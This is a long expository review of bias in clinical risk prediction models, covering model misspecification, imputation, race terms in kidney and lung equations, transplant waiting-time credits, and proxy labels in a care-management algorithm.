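Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used the records of 4,230 patients in Southern California to predict whether cancer would return within three years. One model left out race and ethnicity, another included interactions between them and every other input, and a third approach used a separate model for each group. Compared with the model that left out race and ethnicity, the model with interactions had a lower AUROC for every group, falling from 0.76 to 0.75 for White patients, from 0.79 to 0.75 for Black patients, and from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. Separate models gave nearly the same results as the model with interactions.

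This is what we would expect from the variance argument. The study included only 490 Asian or Pacific Islander patients, of whom about 60 had a recurrence within three years. The interaction model's predictions for them were too extreme, a typical sign of overfitting.

However, both flexible approaches made false negative rates more equal. At a risk threshold of 5%, the difference between the highest and lowest group rates was 8.9 percentage points without race and ethnicity, 2.6 with interactions and 1.2 with separate models. Much of this narrowing came from higher false negative rates in the groups that had the lowest rates before. Separate models reduced the share of recurrences missed among Hispanic patients from 12.0% to 8.3%, but raised it among White patients from 3.1% to 8.4%. The difference in false positive rates grew from 5.6 to 24.1 points.

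*Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities* (Gao and Cui, 2020) made a similar comparison with neural networks on 224 cancer prognosis tasks. African American patients typically made up 12% of the data. A shared network had an average AUROC of 0.73 for European American patients and 0.67 for African American patients, while separate networks averaged 0.71 and 0.58. Training a network on European American patients and then adapting it to African American patients raised the AUROC for African American patients to 0.69.

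Artificial data helped explain these gaps. Separate networks produced a gap whenever one group was smaller, but the shared network produced one only if the groups' data were also distributed differently. With groups of equal size, no approach produced a significant gap, even when the distributions differed. A pooled slope behaves the same way. When the groups are the same size, it is equally wrong for both, so the gap is zero even though the model fits neither group.

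Gao and Cui have weaker evidence that the real groups differ in how their inputs relate to outcomes. They fitted logistic regressions to each group and found that the coefficients barely correlated between groups, with a median correlation of 0.04. But they included tasks with as few as five African American patients per outcome, and coefficients estimated from so few people would hardly correlate even if the true relationships were identical.

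### Curves, combinations and changing hazards

A linear model can harm a group even when the same relationship holds for everyone, because groups may lie on different parts of a curve. Suppose the log-odds of a complication are −3 at every age up to 60 and then rise by 1 per decade. If nearly all the training patients are under 60, the fitted line is almost flat and gives an 80-year-old a risk of about 5%, when the true risk is 27%. An interaction with age group would reduce this error, but a curve that can bend at 60 would remove it without splitting the data.

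Logistic regression also assumes additivity, meaning that each input shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the values of the others. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives the example of a tumor location that raises risk more in men than in women. A model with separate terms for location and sex, but no interaction between them, estimates one effect of location for both sexes, so it underestimates the added risk for men and overestimates it for women.

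An audit by sex could miss the error. In an unpenalized logistic regression with a term for sex, the average predicted risk for each sex always equals the observed rate in the training data. The model underestimates risk for men with the dangerous tumor location and overestimates it for other men, and the two errors cancel in the average for men. An auditor would find them only by checking location and sex together.

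Cox models, which predict the time until an event, add an assumption about time. They describe the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among patients who have not yet had it, as

hazard at time t = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

A Cox model lets the baseline hazard h₀(t) take any shape but assumes that the ratio between two patients' hazards stays constant over time (the proportional hazards assumption). Suppose most patients have a hazard of 0.05 per year, and a small group has a hazard of 0.15 in the first year after surgery and 0.05 from then on. Over five years of follow-up, a Cox model would give the group a constant hazard ratio of about 1.5. It would predict that 7% of the group have the event in the first year, when 14% actually do. By five years it would predict 31% against a true 30%, so an audit of only the five-year predictions would miss the first-year error.

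Such failures are probably common. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, notes that proportional-hazards models are generally misspecified when they omit information that affects prognosis. One reason is that the frailest members of a high-risk group have the event first. Those who remain are healthier, so the group's hazard ratio drifts toward 1 even if it is constant for each individual.

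One check is to compare each group's average predicted survival curve with its observed curve over the whole follow-up, as *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis* (2026) does. But if treatment prevents the event in some high-risk patients, a model that correctly predicts their risk without treatment will appear to overestimate it. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) therefore estimates what would have happened to treated patients had they not been treated.

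### Patients who reach care at different stages

Some models estimate a quantity that nobody observes directly. A disease-progression model infers how severe a chronic disease is from symptoms and test results, and such models have typically assumed that all groups come into care in the same way. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, drop this assumption. Their model has three parts:

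severity at time t = severity at first visit + progression rate × t

test results = a linear function of severity + noise

log of visit rate = β₀ + β₁ × severity + a term for the patient's group

The distributions of severity at the first visit and of progression rate can differ between groups. Because of the last term, the frequency of visits at a given severity can also differ between groups.

Chiang and colleagues first prove that the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameter values always imply different observable data. The model would not be identifiable if the link between severity and test results could also vary by group. Worse test results in one group could then mean either more severe disease or equally severe disease that produces worse results.

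Three further theorems show that a model that ignores one of the differences between groups underestimates severity in groups that arrive sicker, get worse faster or visit less often at the same severity. It overestimates severity in groups that differ in the opposite direction. Each proof covers one difference, but the proofs extend to several at once if all of them disadvantage the same group. Otherwise, the errors could cancel.

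The model estimates severity by combining each noisy test result with the population average. Suppose a test result indicates a severity of 1, patients average 0 at their first visit, and the model weights the two equally. Its estimate is 0.5. If the patient's group actually averages 1 at the first visit, the estimate should be 1. The timing of visits is also evidence of severity. A patient from a group that rarely sees a doctor is probably sicker than average when they do come, and a long absence is weaker evidence that they are well than it would be for other patients.

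In simulations, Chiang and colleagues removed each difference from the model in turn. The table shows the average error in estimated severity, on a scale where first-visit severity in a reference group has a standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Underserved group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Ignores differences in first-visit severity | −0.89 | +1.02 |
| Ignores differences in progression rate | −0.04 | +0.20 |
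| Ignores differences in visit frequency | −0.37 | +0.33 |

The researchers generated the data from the full model's assumptions, which gave that model an advantage. They then fitted the model to the records of 2,942 heart failure patients in a New York hospital system. It estimated that Black patients' first visit came 3.0 years later in the course of the disease than White patients', and Asian patients' 3.8 years later. Black patients also visited 10% less often than White patients with the same severity. A version that ignored these differences gave White patients higher severity estimates and all other groups lower ones. It was also less likely to place visits by Black and Hispanic patients in the top quarter for severity.

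These shifts match the theorems, but nobody can compare them with the patients' true severity because it is unobserved. They also depend on the assumption that a given severity produces the same test results in every group, which cannot be checked from the data.

### Inputs that are missing for some patients

Most models need a value for every input, so developers usually impute missing values, or fill them in with estimates. Every imputation method assumes something about the patients whose values are missing. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes several reasons why groups differ in what is missing. Some groups have less access to tests. Guidelines based on one group's symptoms may not prompt a test in another group. Clinicians may also order a test only when they expect an abnormal result.

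A simple method replaces each missing value with the average of all recorded values. Using the average of the patient's own group looks like an improvement, but it can do harm. Suppose recorded weights average 80 kg overall and 90 kg in group B. Clinicians mostly weigh patients who look heavy, so the unweighed patients in group B actually average 75 kg. The overall average is then wrong by 5 kg and the group's average by 15 kg. For either method, the expected squared error is

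(imputed value − average of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

Imputing missing values with the group average is less accurate than using the overall average when the overall average is closer to the missing values. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the recorded data are not enough to tell which average is closer, and that using group averages can widen the difference in imputation error between groups.

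They then tested several methods on 36,296 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, using 67 laboratory tests from the first day to predict death within the following week. The overall average and the averages by ethnicity gave almost the same AUROC, 0.745 and 0.744. But if a hospital prioritized the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the model based on group averages would miss a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among others. With the overall average, the gap was smaller and reversed. The test set contained only about 3,600 patients, so chance may have contributed to the reversal.

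No method for handling missing values was best for every group. Adding inputs that marked which values were missing raised the AUROC from about 0.74 to 0.79, since the decision to order a test is informative. Combining these inputs with group-specific imputation gave the smallest AUROC gap between Black patients and others of any method, but the largest between publicly and privately insured patients.

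Delord studied inputs that clinicians measure only in some patients, such as lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. Clinicians measured lactate on the first day in 50.6% of 11,362 intensive-care stays. Of those patients, 18.4% died, compared with 10.3% of the rest. Delord trained a model without lactate on the measured patients and applied it to the unmeasured ones. It predicted that 12.3% of them would die, an overestimate of 2 percentage points. A model that included lactate, with values imputed for the unmeasured patients, gave almost exactly the same overestimate.

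Delord proves that the two errors must be equal if the imputation uses only the model's own inputs. Imputation makes the larger model usable for everyone, but it carries the error over and hides it. The error arises when the decision to measure depends on signs of illness, here including mechanical ventilation, that are not among the model's inputs. Selection does no harm, however strong it is, if the decision depends only on those inputs.

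The study compares measured with unmeasured patients and does not examine demographic groups. The average error differs between groups when clinicians test some less often than others. If the model overestimated risk by 2 points for every unmeasured patient and for no one else, the average overestimate would be 1.2 points in a group with 60% unmeasured and 0.8 in a group with 40% unmeasured. The model could instead underestimate risk in a group whose serious illness clinicians tend to overlook, because its unmeasured patients would be sicker than the model assumes. Delord recommends recalibrating predictions separately for measured and unmeasured patients, because a single correction cannot fix errors that differ between them.

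### When a more flexible model helps

If misspecification were the main cause of performance gaps between groups, more flexible models should have smaller gaps. Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, looked for this pattern in the records of about 52,500 adults who had surgery at a hospital in St. Louis. They trained five types of model to predict death within 30 days and acute kidney injury. All five missed a much larger share of kidney injuries in women than in men. Racial gaps were smaller and did not appear for kidney injury, but when predicting death, all five models had a larger share of false alarms among the Black patients they flagged.

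The researchers reasoned that if models were applying the majority's patterns to a minority, the gaps should be largest in rigid models, and training a separate model for each group should reduce them. If the minority had too few patients, the gaps should be largest in flexible models, and balancing the group sizes should reduce them. Neither pattern was clear. The gaps did not differ consistently between logistic regression without interactions and a random forest, a collection of decision trees that can represent interactions. Separate models reduced the gaps somewhat, but balancing the numbers of Black and White patients did not reduce them and in several cases made them worse.

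The researchers balanced the groups by discarding White patients, so the balancing test gives little evidence about what adding Black patients would do. The sex gap may also have a cause that a more flexible model cannot remove. Kidney injury occurred in 4.8% of women and 7.8% of men. When one cut-off applies to everyone, a model tends to miss a larger share of cases in the lower-risk group, even if its predicted risks are accurate. Consistent with this explanation, the share of flagged patients who were false alarms was about the same for both sexes.

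The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes another surgical study, of 112,077 patients, that tested logistic regression and three more flexible models (a neural network and two tree-based models). All four had significantly different error rates between racial groups.

A more flexible model can reduce a gap between groups only if a wrong assumption causes the gap and the inputs contain the information needed to tell where the assumption fails. In the pooled-slope example, suppose x is the only input and has the same distribution in both groups. A patient with any given value of x then has a 90% chance of belonging to the group with slope 1 and a 10% chance of belonging to the group with slope 3. The best possible prediction is therefore 1.2x, however flexible the model. If the inputs also included group membership or a close proxy, a flexible model could learn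 both slopes, provided that the minority group had enough patients to estimate the difference. With too few, partly pooling the slopes would probably predict better than using one common slope or estimating two separate ones.

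## Race terms in clinical equations

Some clinical equations take a patient's race as an input and shift the result for one group by a fixed amount. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) classes these race terms among inductive biases, which are assumptions that developers build into a model. The assumption is that two patients of different races should get different answers even if their test results are identical. Developers usually estimate the size of the shift from data, but they choose the groups and the form of the term themselves. Whether the term helps patients depends largely on why the groups differed in the original data.

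### The kidney multiplier

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in milliliters per minute, scaled to a standard body size. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from blood levels of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A high level suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly, but muscular people also produce more creatinine.

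In 1999 researchers modified the standard equation to raise the estimated GFR (eGFR) of Black patients. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the change rested on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine. Several studies did find that Black participants had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. Researchers treated race as a proxy for muscle mass, but that explanation looks incomplete. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes work by Hsu and colleagues in which leaving out race caused systematic errors even after they accounted for various influences on creatinine other than kidney function.

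The most widely accepted version of the equation dates from 2009 and comes from a research group called CKD-EPI:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. When creatinine is above κ, as in most kidney disease, the min term equals 1 and has no effect. The last factor raises the result by 15.9% for a Black patient. An earlier equation used a factor of 1.212, so the size of the supposed effect depended on the sample and the formula.

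The 2009 data came from 10 studies with 8,254 participants, 2,601 of them Black. The Black and non-Black participants differed in more than race. About 17% of the non-Black participants were kidney donor candidates, who are unusually healthy, compared with 2.7% of the Black participants. Diabetes was more than three times as common among the non-Black participants. The developers fitted one regression to all participants without adjusting for study, so the race factor may partly reflect differences between the studies.

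### One patient, two equations

In 2021 the same group refitted the equation to the same data without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

A joint task force of two US kidney organizations recommended that all American laboratories adopt it immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

For a 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.6, dividing the creatinine by 0.9 gives 4. The 2009 equation then gives 141 × 4^(−1.209) × 0.9929^55 × 1.159, or 141 × 0.187 × 0.676 × 1.159 = 20.7. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.189 × 0.710 = 19.1. The table also shows results for a lower creatinine and for a non-Black man of the same age.

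| Creatinine | 2009, Black man | 2009, non-Black man | 2021, either man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 64.7 | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| 3.6 | 20.7 | 17.8 | 19.1 |

These differences matter because doctors act on cut-offs. An eGFR below 60 is one of the criteria for chronic kidney disease, so with a creatinine of 1.4 the Black man meets it under the 2021 equation but not under the 2009 one. Patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to about 20. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that the race factor could delay Black patients in reaching that point and so make referral or listing less likely.

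This man's eGFR falls to 20 when his creatinine reaches 3.70 under the 2009 equation, but 3.47 under the 2021 equation. If his eGFR is falling by 2 points a year, he loses about ten months of waiting time under the older equation. The refit has the opposite effect on the non-Black man, who used to qualify at a creatinine of 3.27 and now qualifies at 3.47.

### Accuracy against measured kidney function

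The developers tested the equations on 4,050 other people with a measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error, with a plus sign for overestimates. Cystatin C is a second substance in the blood that the kidneys filter.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race factor | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, race factor deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 |
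| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 |

Before 2021, some hospitals had deleted the race factor without refitting the equation, which left a large underestimate of kidney function for Black patients. Refitting without race spreads the error over both groups, like the pooled slope in the earlier example. Black participants made up 31.5% of the development data. When the developers varied that share, the error in each group changed but the difference between the groups did not. On the test data, the difference was 7.6 points for both race-free creatinine equations and 3.2 points for the equation with the race factor.

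The refit looks fairer by another measure, the share of participants whose estimate was within 30% of measured GFR. With the 2009 equation, that share was 85.1% for Black participants and 89.5% for non-Black participants. With the 2021 equation, it was 87.2% and 86.5%. The gap nearly disappeared, mostly through leveling down, since accuracy fell for non-Black participants. For Black participants, the refit replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of about the same size, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

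### Who gains and who loses a diagnosis

More than 5 million US adults change disease stage under the 2021 equation, according to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*. The share with an eGFR below 60 rises from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black adults and falls from 7.5% to 5.9% among non-Black adults. Because there are many more non-Black adults, more people lose a diagnosis than gain one. The equation's developers projected that about 0.6 million more Black adults and about 3.2 million fewer non-Black adults would be classified as having chronic kidney disease.

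*Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* reports the same pattern among patients of the US military health system. The number of Black adults with an eGFR between 45 and 59 rose from 2,574 to 4,488, while the number of non-Black adults in that range fell from 16,416 to 11,109. Below an eGFR of 20, the transplant cut-off, the number of Black adults rose by 33% and the number of non-Black adults fell by 28%.

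An earlier diagnosis helps a Black patient whose kidneys are failing. But the 2021 equation underestimates GFR for Black patients on average, so some will be wrongly diagnosed or miss out on a drug that doctors avoid when kidney function is low. Non-Black patients face the reverse risks of late diagnosis and treatments that are unsafe for their kidneys. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes hospitals' adoption of the equation as uneven. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations called for a nationwide move to race-free eGFR in medication decisions.

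Outside the United States, it is less clear who benefits from the refit. Its baseline reflects a sample that was almost one-third Black, so it overestimates GFR for nearly everyone in a population with few Black patients. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which argues for keeping the older equation, collects the evidence. In Sweden, 36.2% of people with moderate to severe disease moved to a milder category. Among White Parisians, the average overestimate rose from 0.30 to 3.22 points. Among Black Parisians, the 2009 equation had almost no error and the 2021 equation underestimated GFR by 5.09 points, so by this measure the newer equation did worse for both groups. *When equations disagree*, a 2025 study, found that up to 29% of patients in its cohort no longer met the criteria for kidney disease, and warned of delayed diagnosis and referral.

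The effect is smaller in a general population, where few people are close to a cut-off. Among 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam, the refit modestly increased diagnoses in people of African ancestry and left overall classification almost unchanged, according to *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*. The European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 equation without a separate value for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*. That version had the largest error for Black participants in the American test data.

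### Returning lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy, prohibited race-based eGFR formulas on July 27, 2022. Transplant programs could use any formula without a race variable (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). Because the ban did not restore waiting time that Black patients had already lost, OPTN required programs from January 5, 2023 to search old medical records for the date on which each Black candidate would have qualified under a race-free formula, and to add the difference to the candidate's waiting time.

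In March 2026 a team led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi published a national evaluation of the credits. It covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black, and HealthDay reports that 21,119 had received a credit by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the change and then leveled off, and that 7,484 of the credited patients received a kidney during the study.

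The transplant rate for non-Black candidates did not change significantly, but a small loss would have been hard to detect. Donated kidneys are scarce, and non-Black candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one. If every additional transplant had used a kidney that would otherwise have gone to a non-Black candidate, the rate for non-Black candidates would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000. An outside commentator took the lack of a significant change as a sign that the policy had not harmed them, and the overall transplant rate was rising at the time.

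Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. Some had no kidney diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so there was no earlier date to find, and others lacked the paperwork. At one transplant center, the required laboratory results were unavailable for 104 of 274 eligible Black patients, and only 109 received a credit, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. OPTN strengthened its continuing requirements with a policy that took effect in September 2025 (OPTN, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025).

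Assigning the credits required knowing which patients were Black. Khazanchi's team objects to removing race from medical records, which is a separate decision from removing it from a formula. According to Lapid's report on the study, the researchers warn that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the national kidney database could erase decades of progress in monitoring unequal access to transplants.

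### Lung function

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The doctor compares the result with the expected value for someone of the same age, sex and height, which comes from a reference equation. American laboratories commonly lowered the expected value for Black patients by 10–15%, because surveys had found lower average lung volumes in Black people than in White people of the same height. One explanation for the difference was body proportions, but critics attributed it to poverty, air pollution and other conditions that damage lungs.

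The race adjustment can change whether a result counts as abnormal. Suppose a Black man exhales 3.2 liters and the expected value without an adjustment is 4.5 liters. His result is 71% of the expected value, which is abnormal if the cutoff is 80%. A 15% reduction for race lowers the expected value to 3.8 liters, so the same result is 84% of the expected value and counts as normal.

Researchers can test the kidney equations by measuring GFR directly and seeing which equation comes closer. Spirometry already measures the patient's lung volume, but the dispute is about what volume would be normal for that patient. Surveys of healthy people cannot settle that question if the groups they compare grew up in unequal conditions.

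A race-neutral equation raises the expected lung function for Black patients and usually lowers it for White patients, so more Black patients and fewer White patients qualify for a diagnosis, treatment or disability payments. The change can also disadvantage Black patients, for example when a surgeon decides whether a patient's lungs can withstand an operation or an employer requires a minimum lung function.

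The American Thoracic Society now recommends against race-based reference equations for lung testing, a shift that CERCA, a New York City coalition of health systems, counts among its successes. Hospitals have been slower to drop the equations, and in 2024 five of the eight CERCA institutions that chose to work on lung testing were still planning the change, according to DiMe, a digital medicine society.

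### Vaginal birth after cesarean

A woman who has had a cesarean section can plan another or attempt a vaginal birth, which sometimes ends in an emergency cesarean. A widely known calculator from 2007 estimated her chance of delivering vaginally from her age, body mass index, obstetric history and race or ethnicity. If she was Black or Hispanic, the calculator roughly halved her odds. Halving the odds lowers a 75% chance (odds of 3 to 1) to 60% (1.5 to 1).

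The evidence for these terms was that, in hospital records, Black and Hispanic women had succeeded less often than White women with similar values for the other inputs. Nobody had identified a biological cause, and the records could equally reflect differences in care, such as doctors operating sooner on some women. In that case the prediction could help sustain itself, because a low score discourages a woman from trying, or a doctor from supporting her, and her cesarean then looks like further evidence of a low chance. In 2021 the developers published a version without race and ethnicity.

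Changing the calculator may have had little direct effect. DiMe reports that the New York hospitals that examined it found their staff hardly used it, but that race often influenced how staff counseled women anyway. A coalition of Philadelphia-area health systems removed race from both this calculator and spirometry, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024).

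### The case for keeping race

More and more specialties and hospitals are giving up tools that use race, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), an overview by the US health policy organization KFF. The main argument against a general ban is that a model without race can give wrong predictions for the patients the ban is meant to protect.

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, base their version of this argument on how a clinician uses the prediction. They call a prediction polar if patients always prefer one end of the scale, as when a hospital rations organs or places in a care program. Race is then ethically suspect as an input even if it improves accuracy, because it moves some people ahead of others. A prediction is non-polar if the patient and doctor both just want it to be accurate, as when they weigh the benefits and risks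 of a statin. They argue that if race is strongly predictive in such a case, leaving it out leads to worse decisions for every group. Minorities often suffer most, because the remaining coefficients mainly reflect the majority.

Researchers developed the Framingham heart-risk score in a racially homogeneous Massachusetts town, and it led to both over- and undertreatment of some minorities. The score's successor used separate equations for White and African American patients.

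In a hypothetical group of patients with the same test results, a quarter are Black, and a disease will develop in 12% of the Black patients and 8% of the others. A race-blind model gives everyone in the group a risk of 9%. If doctors offer screening at a risk of 10% or higher, none of these patients will be offered it, although the Black patients' risk is above the threshold.

Not screening the Black patients harms them, but the net loss is smaller than the number of missed cases. Screening 1,000 of them would find 120 cases and produce 880 false alarms. At a 10% threshold, nine false alarms offset one detected case, so the 880 offset about 98 cases. The net loss from not screening is therefore equivalent to missing about 22 cases. Adding race changes decisions mainly for patients near the threshold, for whom the benefits and harms of acting are close to equal. The loss is larger when the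 groups' true risks are further apart.

A race term can also compensate for records that are less complete in one group. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups have a family history of a cancer, and that history raises a patient's risk of the cancer from 3% to 9%. The records include every such history in group A but only half of them in group B. Of the group B patients with no recorded history, one in nine actually has one, so their average risk is 3.7%. A model trained mostly on group A would estimate their risk at 3%. A term for group B can correct this, but it should apply only to patients without a recorded history, since patients with one have a risk of 9% in both groups. Asking patients in group B about their families again would solve the problem without using race.

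The eGFR falls on both sides of the line that Paulus and Kent draw, as they acknowledge, because doctors use it both to rank patients for transplants and to set drug doses. A low estimate would help the man with a creatinine of 3.6 join the waiting list, but he benefits from an accurate one when his doctor prescribes a drug.

### Crude categories and better measurements

Opponents of race terms reply that race is a poor proxy for the biological differences developers intend it to represent. Genetic ancestry correlates poorly with common racial categories, according to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*. The 2009 kidney equation also has only two racial categories, so a man with one Black and one White parent could have an eGFR of 20.7 or 17.8 from the same blood sample, depending on which category someone selected for him.

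Race is a crude input that can still improve predictions, as age can, but accuracy alone does not settle whether a clinician should use a race term. Accuracy is a reasonable defense when a model predicts a future event and doctors use it to offer more care to people at higher risk. It is a much weaker defense for lung function equations. If pollution and poverty have reduced the average lung volume of Black people, an equation with a race term can describe that average perfectly and still classify the damage as normal. The birth calculator has a related weakness, because a prediction can be well calibrated for the care women received in the past and still be a poor guide to what they could achieve with better care.

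Measuring cystatin C makes much of the dispute unnecessary, because it depends less on whatever makes creatinine differ between Black and non-Black patients. In the 2021 test data, an equation with cystatin C alone and no race term had a median error below one point in both groups. It was not more precise for individual patients, but combining it with creatinine brought more than 90% of estimates within 30% of measured GFR in both groups. The 2009 creatinine equation, which included race, was less accurate than this for either group. The combined equation still overestimates GFR by 2.9 points in non-Black patients, and *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that the cystatin C test is relatively expensive and not widely available.

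## Training on a stand-in for the outcome

Researchers can check a kidney equation against directly measured GFR, but most clinical models have no such reference. Hospital databases don't record how much care a patient needs, for example. Developers instead train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome of interest. Training minimizes the loss against the proxy, so a model can reach the lowest possible loss and still predict the outcome poorly.

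### How label error reaches the predictions

Any proxy label is the sum of two parts:

proxy = true outcome + error

Under squared loss, the best possible prediction for a patient with inputs x is the average proxy among all patients with those inputs. The error passes straight into it:

prediction = average true outcome given x + average error given x

Errors that average zero cancel out. But suppose the error averages 0 in group A and −d in group B, whatever the inputs. The prediction is then

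average true outcome given x − d × (share of group B among patients with inputs x)

If the inputs identify the group, every prediction for group B is too low by d. If the inputs carry no information about the group, everyone's prediction is too low by the same amount and the ranking of patients doesn't change. Leaving race out of a model therefore protects group B only if the other inputs don't reveal race. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that biased labels did the most damage in datasets whose inputs were strong proxies for group membership.

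More data and a more flexible model don't help, because both bring the model closer to the average of the proxy. The same study found that adding patients from a group with biased labels can hurt that group. When the label bias was relatively weak, the group was sometimes better off if the training set excluded it entirely.

### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented the best-known case. Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems buy software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

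The algorithm in the study used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital that supplied the data, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the program. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

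The researchers compared scores with later costs and health for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score had similar later costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at the same score.

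The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost and Black patients cost $1,800 less at any level of illness. A model that predicts cost perfectly would then give a Black patient with 5 conditions a score of $8,200, the same as a White patient with 4.1 conditions.

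Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the difference in spending. The researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust of the health system and discrimination within it. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the team simulated a selection with no such gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair was equally ill. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used the illnesses patients actually had in the year the score was meant to predict, so the widely quoted 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would do.

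### Changing the label

A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The team trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

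| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. A developer comparing their accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which label to use, yet the choice nearly doubled the Black share of the top group.

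Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but did little to correct the score's bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. It fell partly because the new index included health, which is also what the test measured. Both groups planned to develop the change further for a later version of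 the product.

### Later work on cost labels

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same problem in models they trained on a nationally representative American survey, so it is not limited to one hospital or company.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, reexamined the original case with synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of real ones to protect patients' privacy. They fitted two linear models that differed only in their label, which was cost in one and the number of chronic conditions in the other. The cost model understated Black patients' chronic conditions by about 0.60 more than White patients'. In the conditions model, this difference was 0.13. The cost model also overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more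 than men's, a gap that the conditions model removed. A single label can thus favor one group and disadvantage another, and a check by race alone would have missed the difference between the sexes.

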